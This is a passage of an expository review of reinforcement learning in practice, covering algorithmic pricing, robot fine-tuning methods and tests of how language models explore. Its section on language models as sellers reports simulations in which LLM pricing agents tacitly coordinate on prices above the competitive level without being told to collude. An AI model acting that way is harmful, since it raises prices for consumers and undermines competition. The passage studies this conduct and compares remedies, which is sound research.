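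More patient sellers would give later profits more weight, but extending the cut-off from 165 periods to 400,000 would require a discount factor of about 0.999975. Q-learning works badly with discount factors so close to 1, and in the two-price model the share of runs ending in a high-price strategy falls towards zero. Slower decay allows more exploration but also delays the thresholds. Den Boer and colleagues concede that some combination of settings might pay off soon enough, but argue that a firm that searched for one could hardly claim that its program had learned to collude on its own.

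The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive strategies only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". This follows if the objective has a discount factor of 0.95 per hourly period, but no real firm discounts its profits by 5% an hour. At an interest rate of 3.7% a year, the effective horizon is about 27 years, and profits from year 46 onwards still make up about 19% of the total weight. For such a firm, the stronger objection is that learning to collude would require running the same program against the same rival, in an unchanged market, for 46 years.

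A firm might also do better with a different program. Den Boer and colleagues ran Exp3 against Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9999, which corresponds to a discount rate of 3.7% a year if prices change daily. When both sellers used Q-learning, each had a discounted profit gain of 49%. A seller that switched to Exp3 raised its gain to 62% and reduced its rival's to 26%. At a discount factor of 0.95, the choice made almost no difference because neither program had time to learn.

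### Training in advance and faster algorithms

A firm could train its program in a simulator and deploy it only once it had learned to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving programs that had already converged new rivals. The average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The new pairs then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though to a somewhat lower level, so the earlier training had some value.

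Den Boer and colleagues reply that even this recovery takes longer than the sellers' horizon. Relying on a simulator is a further problem, because a firm has to learn from real sales how its customers respond to prices. A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the rules are known in advance, but a pricing program has no such rules to practise with.

Other algorithms learn faster than Q-learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaces it with soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates long-run values and another chooses prices. An observation at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, whereas Q-learning updates a single table entry. The program learns from batches of stored observations and can explore more in some situations than in others. It also maximises average profit per period, so it needs no discount factor.

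Frick ran 100 simulations of the two-seller market, each lasting 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The final profit gain ranged from about 10% to 60%, with a mean of about 30%. The mean is well below the gains from Q-learning, and below the 40% that sellers would get by choosing prices at random from Frick's range.

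The most prominent result in Frick's paper, 36%, is a share of tests on individual sellers, although the abstract describes it as a share of simulations. At the end of each run, Frick stopped the learning and forced one seller to switch for one period to the price with the highest immediate profit. Both sellers then followed their learned policies, and Frick compared the first seller's profit over 100 periods with what it would have earned without the switch. Testing each seller in 100 runs gave 200 tests, and in 36% of them the switch did not increase the seller's profit. A run has high prices that neither seller gains by undercutting only if both of its tests come out this way, so at most 36 runs can have met this standard, and possibly far fewer did.

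The share also means little unless prices are high. After 10,000 periods it was 41%, but prices were still close to the competitive level, where a seller has nothing to gain from a price cut even without any threat of retaliation. When price cuts were profitable, the gain was usually tiny, often a few hundredths of a percent or less.

Frick mentions a still faster case, in which PPO, the policy-gradient method, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. But the PPO sellers kept their prices high whatever the rival did, so any competitor could have profited by undercutting them. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, PPO generally moved towards competitive prices. Its behaviour evidently depends on the set-up, and the high prices in Frick's case may not last.

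### Margins at German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. According to Frick's summary, mean margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when only one station adopted it. This difference matters because software that merely helped a station estimate demand or save labour could have raised its margin even if its neighbour did not use it.

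Margins rose gradually over about two years. The stations changed prices about once an hour on average, so two years is roughly 17,500 periods. That is about a third of the time in Frick's simulations and less than a twentieth of the shortest time in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. The stations may have used faster learning methods, started from earlier data or followed human-written rules. Frick notes that it remains an open question whether trial-and-error learning explains the rise. The study is therefore good evidence that prices can rise when competitors all use pricing software, but it doesn't confirm the Q-learning simulations.

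### Language models as sellers

A language model is trained on text about competition, so it does not have to discover from scratch that price wars reduce profits. It can also learn in context from the market history. Fish and colleagues ran the first experiments with language models as sellers, which Garra (2026) describes in detail in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. They placed two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods, or 12.5 days if prices are set hourly. Each copy received the history of the last 100 periods and its own written plans, but not the demand formula.

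Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each, and average prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive level under both. One version warned against actions that would undermine profitability, and many of its runs came close to monopoly profits. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a competitor can increase sales, and it led to substantially lower prices. Neither version included an instruction to collude. The researchers also restarted some runs from an earlier point after adding a concern about price wars to a model's written plans, and the model then charged more than it had the first time.

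Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, 29% ended above the competitive price. Both the model and the prompt wording affect the result, so the speed of learning does not guarantee high prices.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used a model based on DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each combination. A run counted as converged when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. This is a much weaker test than Calvano and colleagues', because it requires only that prices be close together, not that either seller's policy has settled. Two patient sellers, whose prompts gave a discount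 factor of 0.95, converged after 195 periods on average, so they had reached similar prices after about 95 periods, or four days of hourly pricing.

| Sellers | Periods until converged | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the current period | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees the rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
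| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | not within 1,000 | 1.58 | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 208 | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient | 542 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient | not within 1,000 | 1.51 | 15% |

The percentages for three or more sellers differ from those that Keppo and colleagues report. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and get 36% for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. With the same demand formula, it is 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. On this basis, three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and four raised prices by about as much as two did. Five still had trouble coordinating, but their prices were further above the competitive price than the 3% suggests.

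Differences in patience and information reduced prices much more than differences in model size did. A seller that considers only the current period has no reason to avoid retaliation, and one that cannot see its rival's prices has difficulty telling when to retaliate. A larger model paired with a smaller one took more than twice as long to converge as two models of equal size, but the pair reached almost the same price, with the larger model leading.

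Mixing models from different companies has no simple effect either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets of four sellers for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as possible. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from a monopoly, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Across all mixed markets, collusion was not significantly lower than in the uniform ones. It was significantly below the uniform average only when each seller used a different model. Adding Gemini sellers tended to make a market more collusive, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

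How a firm deploys a model can matter more than which model it uses. In Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products, language-model sellers kept prices high when they set a price every period and saw all past prices, including the rival's. Other sellers assigned probabilities to prices every 25 periods, using a summary of their own results, and moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. In further tests, asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history lowered prices much more.

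Fast learning can also be profitable without collusion. Over 2,000 periods, language-model sellers of the second kind earned 71–72% of total profits against Exp3, PPO, UCB and another standard learner, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. Sellers of the first kind did less well against a program that could work out what every price would have earned. One such program priced just below the language model's high prices and took 71% of the profits over 300 periods. An agent that is still learning can therefore lose money to a faster rival as well as through its own experiments.

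### What competition authorities can infer

Competition law usually targets explicit agreements. Authorities have been relatively tolerant of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without such an agreement, partly because people find it hard to achieve. Calvano and colleagues show that this tolerance may be risky, since simple programs can learn to keep prices high and retaliate against price cuts without communicating. Their experiments don't show that a firm could profit from this within a realistic time.

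Den Boer and colleagues make a strong case that Q-learning of this kind is not a practical threat. It learns slowly, and the experiments give both sellers the same algorithm, settings, price menu and start date, which in practice might itself require an agreement. They see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing software unless firms use it to carry out a cartel agreement or design it to collude. But their argument about slow learning doesn't apply to language models that reach high prices within a few hundred periods. Lee's results also weaken the argument about identical sellers, since models from different companies can keep prices high together.

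The case for concern about language models rests on simulations, most of which use one simple demand formula and small or older models. Keppo and colleagues note that real deployments are too recent to have produced much public data. Still, their results suggest that authorities might look first at the sharing of competitors' price data, which makes retaliation easier, and at mergers, which could make coordination easier by giving sellers the same planning horizon. The US Department of Justice targeted information-sharing in its case against RealPage.

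Garra compared three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, even under the prompt that had produced higher prices. Adding a competitor that entered the market at random had the largest effect. Changing the sellers' incentives or their competition therefore worked better than telling them not to collude, at least with the one model tested.

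If authorities hold someone liable, the seller that raises prices may be the wrong target. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini started with the highest price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less and sold more.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a replica of its market. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the test must reproduce the program's prompt and model, the information it receives and the rivals it faces. The test's length also matters, because a few hundred periods could reveal high prices among language-model sellers, but a Q-learning program with Calvano and colleagues' settings would still be choosing almost entirely at random. Any high prices it charged during such a short test would come from the set of prices its designers had given it to choose from.

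## Shortening the learning with earlier experience

Many agents can do part of their learning before deployment, although a pricing program has no fixed rules to practise with. Earlier learning can help robots a lot, because every trial takes time and wears out parts. A robot arm that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, but if each attempt at a task takes 40 seconds, including the reset, it can make only 90 attempts in that time. The reward often comes only at the end of an attempt, for example 1 if the plug is in the socket and 0 if it isn't.

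If an agent is rewarded only for making 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. An agent that has learned from earlier experience to make each choice correctly 95% of the time succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of attempts and gets its first reward after about three. The experience can come from a simulator, recorded data, human demonstrations or a model pretrained on other tasks, and many robot systems combine several of these.

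### Practice in a simulator

A simulator can run many copies of a robot at once without risk of damage. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies this way in *π_RL*. Their settings for the shortest tasks in one benchmark allow about 61 million simulated steps, which would take a real robot 71 days of continuous movement at ten steps a second. For a test on a real arm, they built a photorealistic copy of its workspace, gave the policy 20 examples from a motion planner and then let it practise in the copy. The policy succeeded in 40% of attempts on the real arm without further training, while one that had only imitated the 20 examples failed.

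This approach assumes that actions have similar effects in the simulator and in reality, and that the cameras produce similar images. When they don't, a policy succeeds in simulation and fails on the robot. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) attributes much of one such failure to the friction of the simulated gripper pads, which an earlier system had set to 100. At that setting, any grasp that pressed on an object held it, even an implausible one. Lower friction removed these grasps but made learning harder. Of the four values tested, from 0.5 to 2, only the highest gave stable training. Designers may therefore have to accept some mismatch for the agent to learn at all.

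Engineers can measure the mismatch and correct the simulator to reduce it. *DAPPT* (2026) describes sending the same commands to a simulated and a real arm, comparing their paths and adjusting the simulated controller. Engineers can also vary the simulator at random during training, so that reality looks like one more variation to the agent. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid robot's walking success under changed lighting and camera conditions was 41% without such variation in training and 90% with it. Success was 87% with only the lighting varied and 48% with only the camera varied. These tests took place in a simulator, so they measure tolerance of variation, not success in a real room.

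Which variations help most depends on the task. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that camera position and table height mattered most for robots that handle objects, both in simulation and in reality. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that choosing the ranges of variation takes careful tuning and a lot of human effort.

In *ARSTAG* (2026), the better of two policies trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 57.5% to 77.5% of attempts on real robots, depending on the task. Stacking small blocks and inserting screws, which require tight tolerances, were still hard, possibly in part because of errors in the simulator.

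### Recorded data and demonstrations

An agent can also learn from records of earlier attempts. For example, a health app could start from other patients' data. Q-learning and related methods can use a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of which policy chose the action. But the records need to cover the actions that the agent will later compare. The value estimates for other actions are guesses, which makes Q-learning's overestimation worse.

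Because of this mismatch, performance drops when the agent starts to act. *TwinRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates fell for every method tested when robots moved from imitating demonstrations to learning online. It attributes the drop to records that were mostly expert demonstrations, which contain few mistakes and recoveries. One remedy is to alternate between collecting data and training on it. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a system that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections, giving more weight to actions that turned out better than expected. RECAP more than doubled the rate at which robots completed jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry.

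Demonstrations can be useful even without rewards. A person operates the robot remotely, and the policy learns to copy the person's actions, a method called behavioural cloning. It assumes that the demonstrator is competent and that the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, cite a worst-case result for tasks with H steps, S states and T demonstrations. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the copy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by about

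H² × S / T

The square appears because the copy can make a mistake at any of the H steps, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations.

A copy can also lack an action that it needs in order to improve. Suppose an expert frees a stuck plug by nudging it to the left in 5% of attempts. Ten demonstrations have a 60% chance of including no nudge. A policy that copies the observed frequencies exactly will then never try one, so practice cannot teach it that nudging works. If the copy nudges a tenth as often as the expert, it needs about ten times as many attempts to see the result. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, the copy lacks a necessary action at least half the time, and no amount of practice with its own actions will then find a near-optimal policy. They propose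 copying the expert closely where demonstrations are plentiful and varying the actions more where demonstrations are scarce.

Xu and colleagues' TwinRL experiments show the same problem on a real robot. The robot had to insert a block, but its 30 demonstrations covered only one part of the workspace. In the other part, it never succeeded at first and still earned no consistent reward after 40,000 training steps (about two hours). Human corrections helped much more in the familiar part, where success passed 90% in about 45 minutes. Learning in the unfamiliar part stayed slower and less stable.

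They then built a simulated copy of the workspace from smartphone video and used it to generate 30 demonstrations for the uncovered part, which raised success there from 0% to 62.5% before any practice. When simulated practice was added, robots reached nearly 100% on four tasks after about 20 minutes of real practice. Simulated failures were less useful. In one test, a robot that started with records of 20 simulated successes reached 100% in 3,500 steps. With 40 simulated failures added, it reached only 70% after 7,000 steps, perhaps because the simulated failures were unlike the real ones.

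### EXPO-FT: editing a pretrained policy

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a short sequence of robot movements, called an action chunk. Developers train it on demonstrations of many tasks, so it can often do part of a new task at once. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, start with such a model, π0.5, and fine-tune it on 10 to 40 demonstrations of the new task. The robot then practises as follows:

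1. The model proposes eight chunks, a₁ to a₈.
2. A small network proposes an edit to each, e₁ to e₈. No part of an edit can exceed a limit of 0.05 to 0.2, depending on the task.
3. A learned value function Q estimates the long-run reward of all 16 candidates, the originals and the edited versions a₁ + e₁ to a₈ + e₈. The robot carries out the one with the highest estimate.
4. A person watches and can take over with a hand controller. The person's movements replace the robot's and go into the stored data.

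After four or eight steps, which take less than a second, the robot repeats the process. The value function learns from a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. To limit overestimation, it keeps ten estimates and calculates each target from the lower of two picked at random. The edit network learns to raise the estimated value, while the large model continues to learn by imitation from the stored data.

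Dong and colleagues compared EXPO-FT with four alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning uses the demonstrations alone. HG-DAgger also imitates human corrections but uses no reward. DSRL leaves the model unchanged and learns which random noise to feed it, which amounts to choosing among movements that the model can already produce. HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch with human corrections. The table shows successes in 30 trials:

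| Task | Online data (minutes) | Supervised | HG-DAgger | DSRL | HIL-SERL | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg | 18 | 16 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 30 |
| Hang first light bulb | 18 | 23 | 18 | – | – | 30 |
| Hang second light bulb | 35 | 21 | 25 | – | – | 30 |
| Plug in the lights | 16 | 23 | 24 | – | – | 30 |
| Scoop candy | 20 | 22 | 28 | – | – | 30 |
| Pick up a cube | 14 | 22 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
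| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 | 14 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Pot a pool ball | 18 | 23 | 14 | 25 | 1 | 30 |
| Average | 19.1 | 20.5 | 22.1 | 19 | 5.5 | 30 |

At ten steps a second, 19.1 minutes is about 11,500 steps. The improvement is very large for so little practice, but 30 trials can't establish very high reliability, because a policy that fails one time in ten would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time.

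The comparison mainly measures speed, because training time on each task depended on how quickly learning converged. HIL-SERL had worked reliably in its original tests, which used a narrower range of starting positions. With more data it reached 27 on the cube task, but only 13 on the pool shot. DSRL averaged 19 on its four tasks, barely above supervised fine-tuning's 18.8 on the same tasks.

In further tests on one or two of the tasks, EXPO-FT took longer to learn without human corrections or without the pretrained starting point, but it still reached 30 out of 30 in both cases.

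### RL Token: learning the hardest few seconds

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, uses a different design in RL Token. Xu and colleagues fine-tune a newer model, π0.6, on demonstrations of the task, then freeze it and train only small networks during practice. The large model turns images into a long list of internal numbers. An added network compresses these into one short vector, the "RL token", which must retain enough information for a second network to reconstruct the original numbers. The vector therefore keeps much of what the model has extracted from the images but is small enough for fast learning.

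A small policy network receives the token, the robot's position and the model's proposed chunk, and outputs a chunk of its own. Its training maximises

Q(chunk) − β × (distance from the model's proposal)²

where β sets how strongly the proposal holds the policy back. The network could do well on the second term by just copying the proposal, so in training Xu and colleagues hide the proposal from it half the time.

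The small policy takes over only for the most precise part of the task, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps at 50 steps a second. Grouping the steps into chunks of ten leaves 25 to 100 decisions between the start and the reward, so information about success passes back through far fewer decisions. Two methods that chose one step at a time failed to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable.

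The robot's success rate at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and on some tasks it completed the precise part up to three times as fast. On the Ethernet task, half of the trained policy's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug didn't go in at first, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done.

### Real-Time EXPO-FT: learning while the scene moves

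Large models take time to calculate an action, and a moving object changes position in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adapts EXPO-FT to this problem. The large model proposes actions while the robot is still carrying out the previous chunk. The small network then edits them using the latest camera image, and the value function chooses among the results.

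They tested this on four tasks: picking a block off a rotating plate, balancing a ball, taking an object from another moving arm and kicking a ball past a moving defender. In three of the tasks, they added a delay to bring the total delay to about 167 milliseconds, or five steps. With online data capped at ten minutes per task and no human corrections, average success rose from 42% to 97%. Two tasks reached 30 out of 30, while ball balancing and kicking were at 28 when the time ran out.

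Part of this gain came from handling the delay better, before any practice. The model that scored 42% was fine-tuned but doesn't allow for the delay. Real-Time EXPO-FT starts from a model trained to continue smoothly from the movements already under way, and such a model scored 60% without online learning. So the ten minutes of practice account for roughly the rise from 60% to 97%. The original EXPO-FT, given the same kind of model, reached 83%.

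### What the minutes leave out

The reported minutes count the time robots spent collecting data during online learning. The table lists some of the other work:

| | EXPO-FT | RL Token | Real-Time EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online data per task | 14–35 minutes | 15 minutes to 5 hours | up to 10 minutes |
| Demonstrations per task | 10–40 | 1–10 hours | enough for about 30% success |
| Resets between attempts | by hand or automatic | left out of the data time | by hand or automatic |
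| Source of the reward | a detector for each task | a person judges each attempt | a detector for each task |
| Human corrections | yes, falling to none | optional | none |

Pretraining is the largest source of earlier experience. According to Xu and colleagues, models of this kind are pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Developers can reuse a pretrained model for many tasks, but they have to repeat the work in the table for each new one. Practice on one kind of task may help little with another. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on 45 simulated tasks and tested it on five different ones, its success fluctuated without clearly improving.

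Resets and other overhead can take longer than the practice itself. On the Ethernet task, RL Token overtook the original model after five minutes of data, but the experiment took about 40 minutes. At the same ratio, EXPO-FT's 19.1 minutes of practice would require about two and a half hours in total, although its robots could reset some tasks without help.

Programming the reward also takes work. For the candy task, Dong and colleagues wrote a program that looks for candy-coloured pixels in the scoop and then checks that the candy has reached the right container. Their detectors were over 95% accurate, which still allows errors in up to one attempt in 20. A person judged the final trials, so detector errors can't explain the 30 out of 30 result.

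A factory that uses a robot for one task all year can easily make up the time spent on setup. For a household robot that meets a new task every day, preparing the demonstrations and the detector could take longer than the job. These training times also depend on someone being available to arrange the scene and, in two of the systems, to correct the robot, and those corrections can prevent damage as well as speed up learning. The times are therefore a poor estimate of how long an unattended robot would need.

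### The cost of staying close to the pretrained policy

Staying close to the pretrained policy speeds learning because it limits the search. A chunk in RL Token is 140 numbers, and most combinations would move the arm uselessly. Many attempts near the model's proposal already succeed or almost succeed, so the value function soon has both successes and failures to learn from. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty for distance reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method.

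The same penalty can rule out a better solution that is far away. Suppose the model grips a plug from above and succeeds 60% of the time, while a grip from the side, at a distance of 2, would succeed 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the side grip is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, which exceeds the gain of 0.3. Training would therefore favour the grip from above even if both success rates were known exactly. With β = 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.2, and the side grip becomes the better choice. The robot might still never find it, because grips halfway between the two may always fail, and training that improves the policy through small changes would then return to the grip from above.

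EXPO-FT strictly limits each edit, but the centre of its search can move. The large model learns from the stored data, so an edited movement can become part of a later proposal. A series of small edits can therefore add up to a large change, provided each one helps. When Dong and colleagues froze the large model, the robot no longer reached 30 out of 30 with the same amount of data. Human corrections can make larger changes at once, because the edit limit doesn't apply to them. A person who takes over and grips the plug from the side adds an example of the distant solution directly to the data.

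Designers can use an agent's logs to judge whether it needs more practice or demonstrations. If rewards are becoming more frequent, more practice is likely to help. If attempts from some starting positions have never earned a reward, as in the uncovered part of the TwinRL workspace, a few demonstrations from those positions will probably help more than another two hours of practice.

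## Judging language models that learn within a task

The robots in these experiments improved because training changed their weights. A language model can also learn in context, from past results in its input, while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the reminder app uses a language model each afternoon to choose which of two wordings to send, and gives it a list of past wordings and their outcomes. The same weights may produce "A" on day 3 and "B" on day 30 because the list has changed. The model can do this without anyone programming a learning rule such as UCB1, but nobody can be sure what rule it follows.

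The model loses what it learns this way when the task ends, unless someone saves the record. The deployment period is therefore one task, or as many decisions as fit in the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Transformer reports that several models have windows of one to two million tokens (words or parts of words). If each decision adds 500 tokens of reasoning and results, a million tokens hold 2,000 decisions. That is easily enough for the standard test to distinguish success rates of 50% and 80%, which takes 72 decisions, but not 50% and 55%, which takes 3,120.

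### Bandit tests and suffix failure

Later tests followed the pattern set by *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). In its main problem, a model repeatedly chooses among five buttons. One gives a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four does so 40% of the time. The prompt describes the problem, gives the number of rounds and lists the results so far. The researchers tried 32 versions of the prompt on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

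Most of their runs lasted 100 rounds, and they made only 10 or 20 runs of each version because every round requires a call to the model. Total reward is too noisy a measure at that scale. A good learner spends much of the first 100 rounds exploring, so it may earn little more than one that got stuck early. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for signs of lasting failure, mainly the suffix failure:

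suffix failure rate = runs in which the best option is never chosen in the second half / all runs

An agent that has ignored the best button for 50 rounds will probably keep ignoring it. The suffix failure rate separates good learners from bad ones much more clearly than reward does. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports average rewards of 0.564 for a UCB rule and 0.503 for a greedy rule in 500-round simulations of the same problem. The suffix failure rate was 1% for the UCB rule and 47% for the greedy rule.

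A model that presses all five buttons equally often has no suffix failures, yet it has learned nothing. To detect this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also took the share of rounds in which the model chose its least-used button and multiplied it by the number of buttons. The result is 1 if the model chose every button equally often and close to 0 if it almost never chose one of them.

With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. Only one combination of model and prompt succeeded. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason before answering, and a summary of the number of presses and average reward for each button. In 40 runs of 200 rounds each, this combination had very few suffix failures and earned about as much as Thompson sampling. It failed when the raw list of results replaced the summary.

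Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that GPT-4 kept up with UCB and Thompson sampling on two options when the gap between them was 0.4 or more, but struggled when it was 0.2. Telling models to find out which option was best also worked better than telling them to pull the best one.

### Results for newer models

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which a model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two partners, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the prompt showed both partners' records and included a reminder that a partner with few attempts might be worth trying more. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, and in many runs it was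 the less accurate one.

Ending up with the worse partner is weak evidence of bad exploration in so short a run. Even if a model tried each partner 25 times, the worse one would have the better record about a quarter of the time, and using it for all 50 rounds loses only five correct answers on average. Stronger evidence is that the models stopped testing early, some of them even when the gap between partners was large. When partner A was right 10% of the time and partner B 50%, Qwen still often sent A nearly every question. Choi and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to early results, but a preference for the partner listed first could also explain it, since luck would rarely keep A ahead for long. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but less than UCB.

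Models can explore too little even without noise. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. A simple program that spread 80% of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point found so far reached 94% of the maximum, while GPT-5 reached 85%. In a second task, some branches of a tree start well and then stop improving, while others start badly and end much higher. GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum with 36 queries and 77% with 60, compared with 94% and 97% for another simple program. The researchers designed both the tasks and the programs, which may favour the programs, but the records clearly show the models' habit of searching around an early success.

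Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested more recent models in October 2026 and found errors in both directions. Their simulated laboratory has 160,000 candidate proteins and a budget of 60 measurements, each with a random error of about 7%. An agent can measure a new candidate or re-test an old one, and at the end it picks one candidate. They split the shortfall of this final choice into two parts:

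shortfall = (best available − best measured) + (best measured − final choice)

The first part is large when the agent explores too little, and the second is large when it relies on a reading that was high by chance. The table gives results on artificial data, where the starting candidate is worth 6.87 and the best 8.76. The scripted rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries small changes to it.

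| Agent | Measurements spent on re-tests | Value of final choice | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 43% |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 53% |

The first three models chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule and then often picked a candidate it had measured only once. Karim and Keon tuned the rule after the runs, an advantage the models didn't have. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the rule on one of two real protein datasets, although that lead is uncertain.

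### How names and signs affect exploration

A bandit algorithm ignores what its options are called, but a language model has read text in which "highest" usually means more than "lowest". In August 2026, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested how much this matters. Their agents chose among three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", attached either correctly or with the top and bottom swapped. The table shows regret when the options were clothing recommendations, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 always choosing the worst:

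| Agent | Meaningless names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

OLMo chose the worst option every time when that option was named "Highest". Gemini mostly ignored such labels, but when the names drew on knowledge of clothing, its regret was 0.07 if they were helpful and 0.56 if they were misleading. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but a change from 0.01 to 0.90 is too large to be luck.

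Accurate names are useful because they can remove the need to learn, much as demonstrations do for a robot. They also make an evaluation hard to interpret, since a model that finds the best option may have learned from the rewards or read the label. Running the same test with the names swapped would show which it did. A warning that names might mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot. Both prompts tended to reduce regret when the names were misleading and raise it when they were helpful.

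The models also explored much more when all rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75, which does not change the gaps between them or which option is best. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare rewards with an expected scale. A greedy learner that initially values every option at 0 behaves the same way, staying with the first option that gives 25 but leaving one that gives −25. Designers can therefore unintentionally change how much a model explores through their choice of zero point for the rewards.

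### Summaries and outside algorithms

The kind of summary that helped GPT-4 in the button test does not always work. Choi and colleagues' prompt already gave each partner's number of attempts and success rate, and the models still settled on a partner too early. In Karim and Keon's laboratory, a running summary of the readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points in the three models that re-tested too much. A list of untried candidates reduced the share in all three, because it gave the models new candidates to try, which a summary of old ones could not. On one protein dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek averaged only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements without the list, and their final choices were much better with it.

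Gemini 3.1 Pro needed the opposite remedy. Karim and Keon replaced its last round of measurements with re-tests of its top candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of what the model lost by picking the wrong candidate.

Summaries also become less useful as the number of contexts grows. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that an agent may then try each option only once or twice per context, so averaging condenses the data very little.

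An outside algorithm can handle the exploration instead. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and partners that were right 60% and 40% of the time. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse partner in most of the last ten rounds:

| Help given to the model | Locked in to the worse partner |
|---|---|
| Records only | 50% |
| Records and the UCB formula | 23% |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

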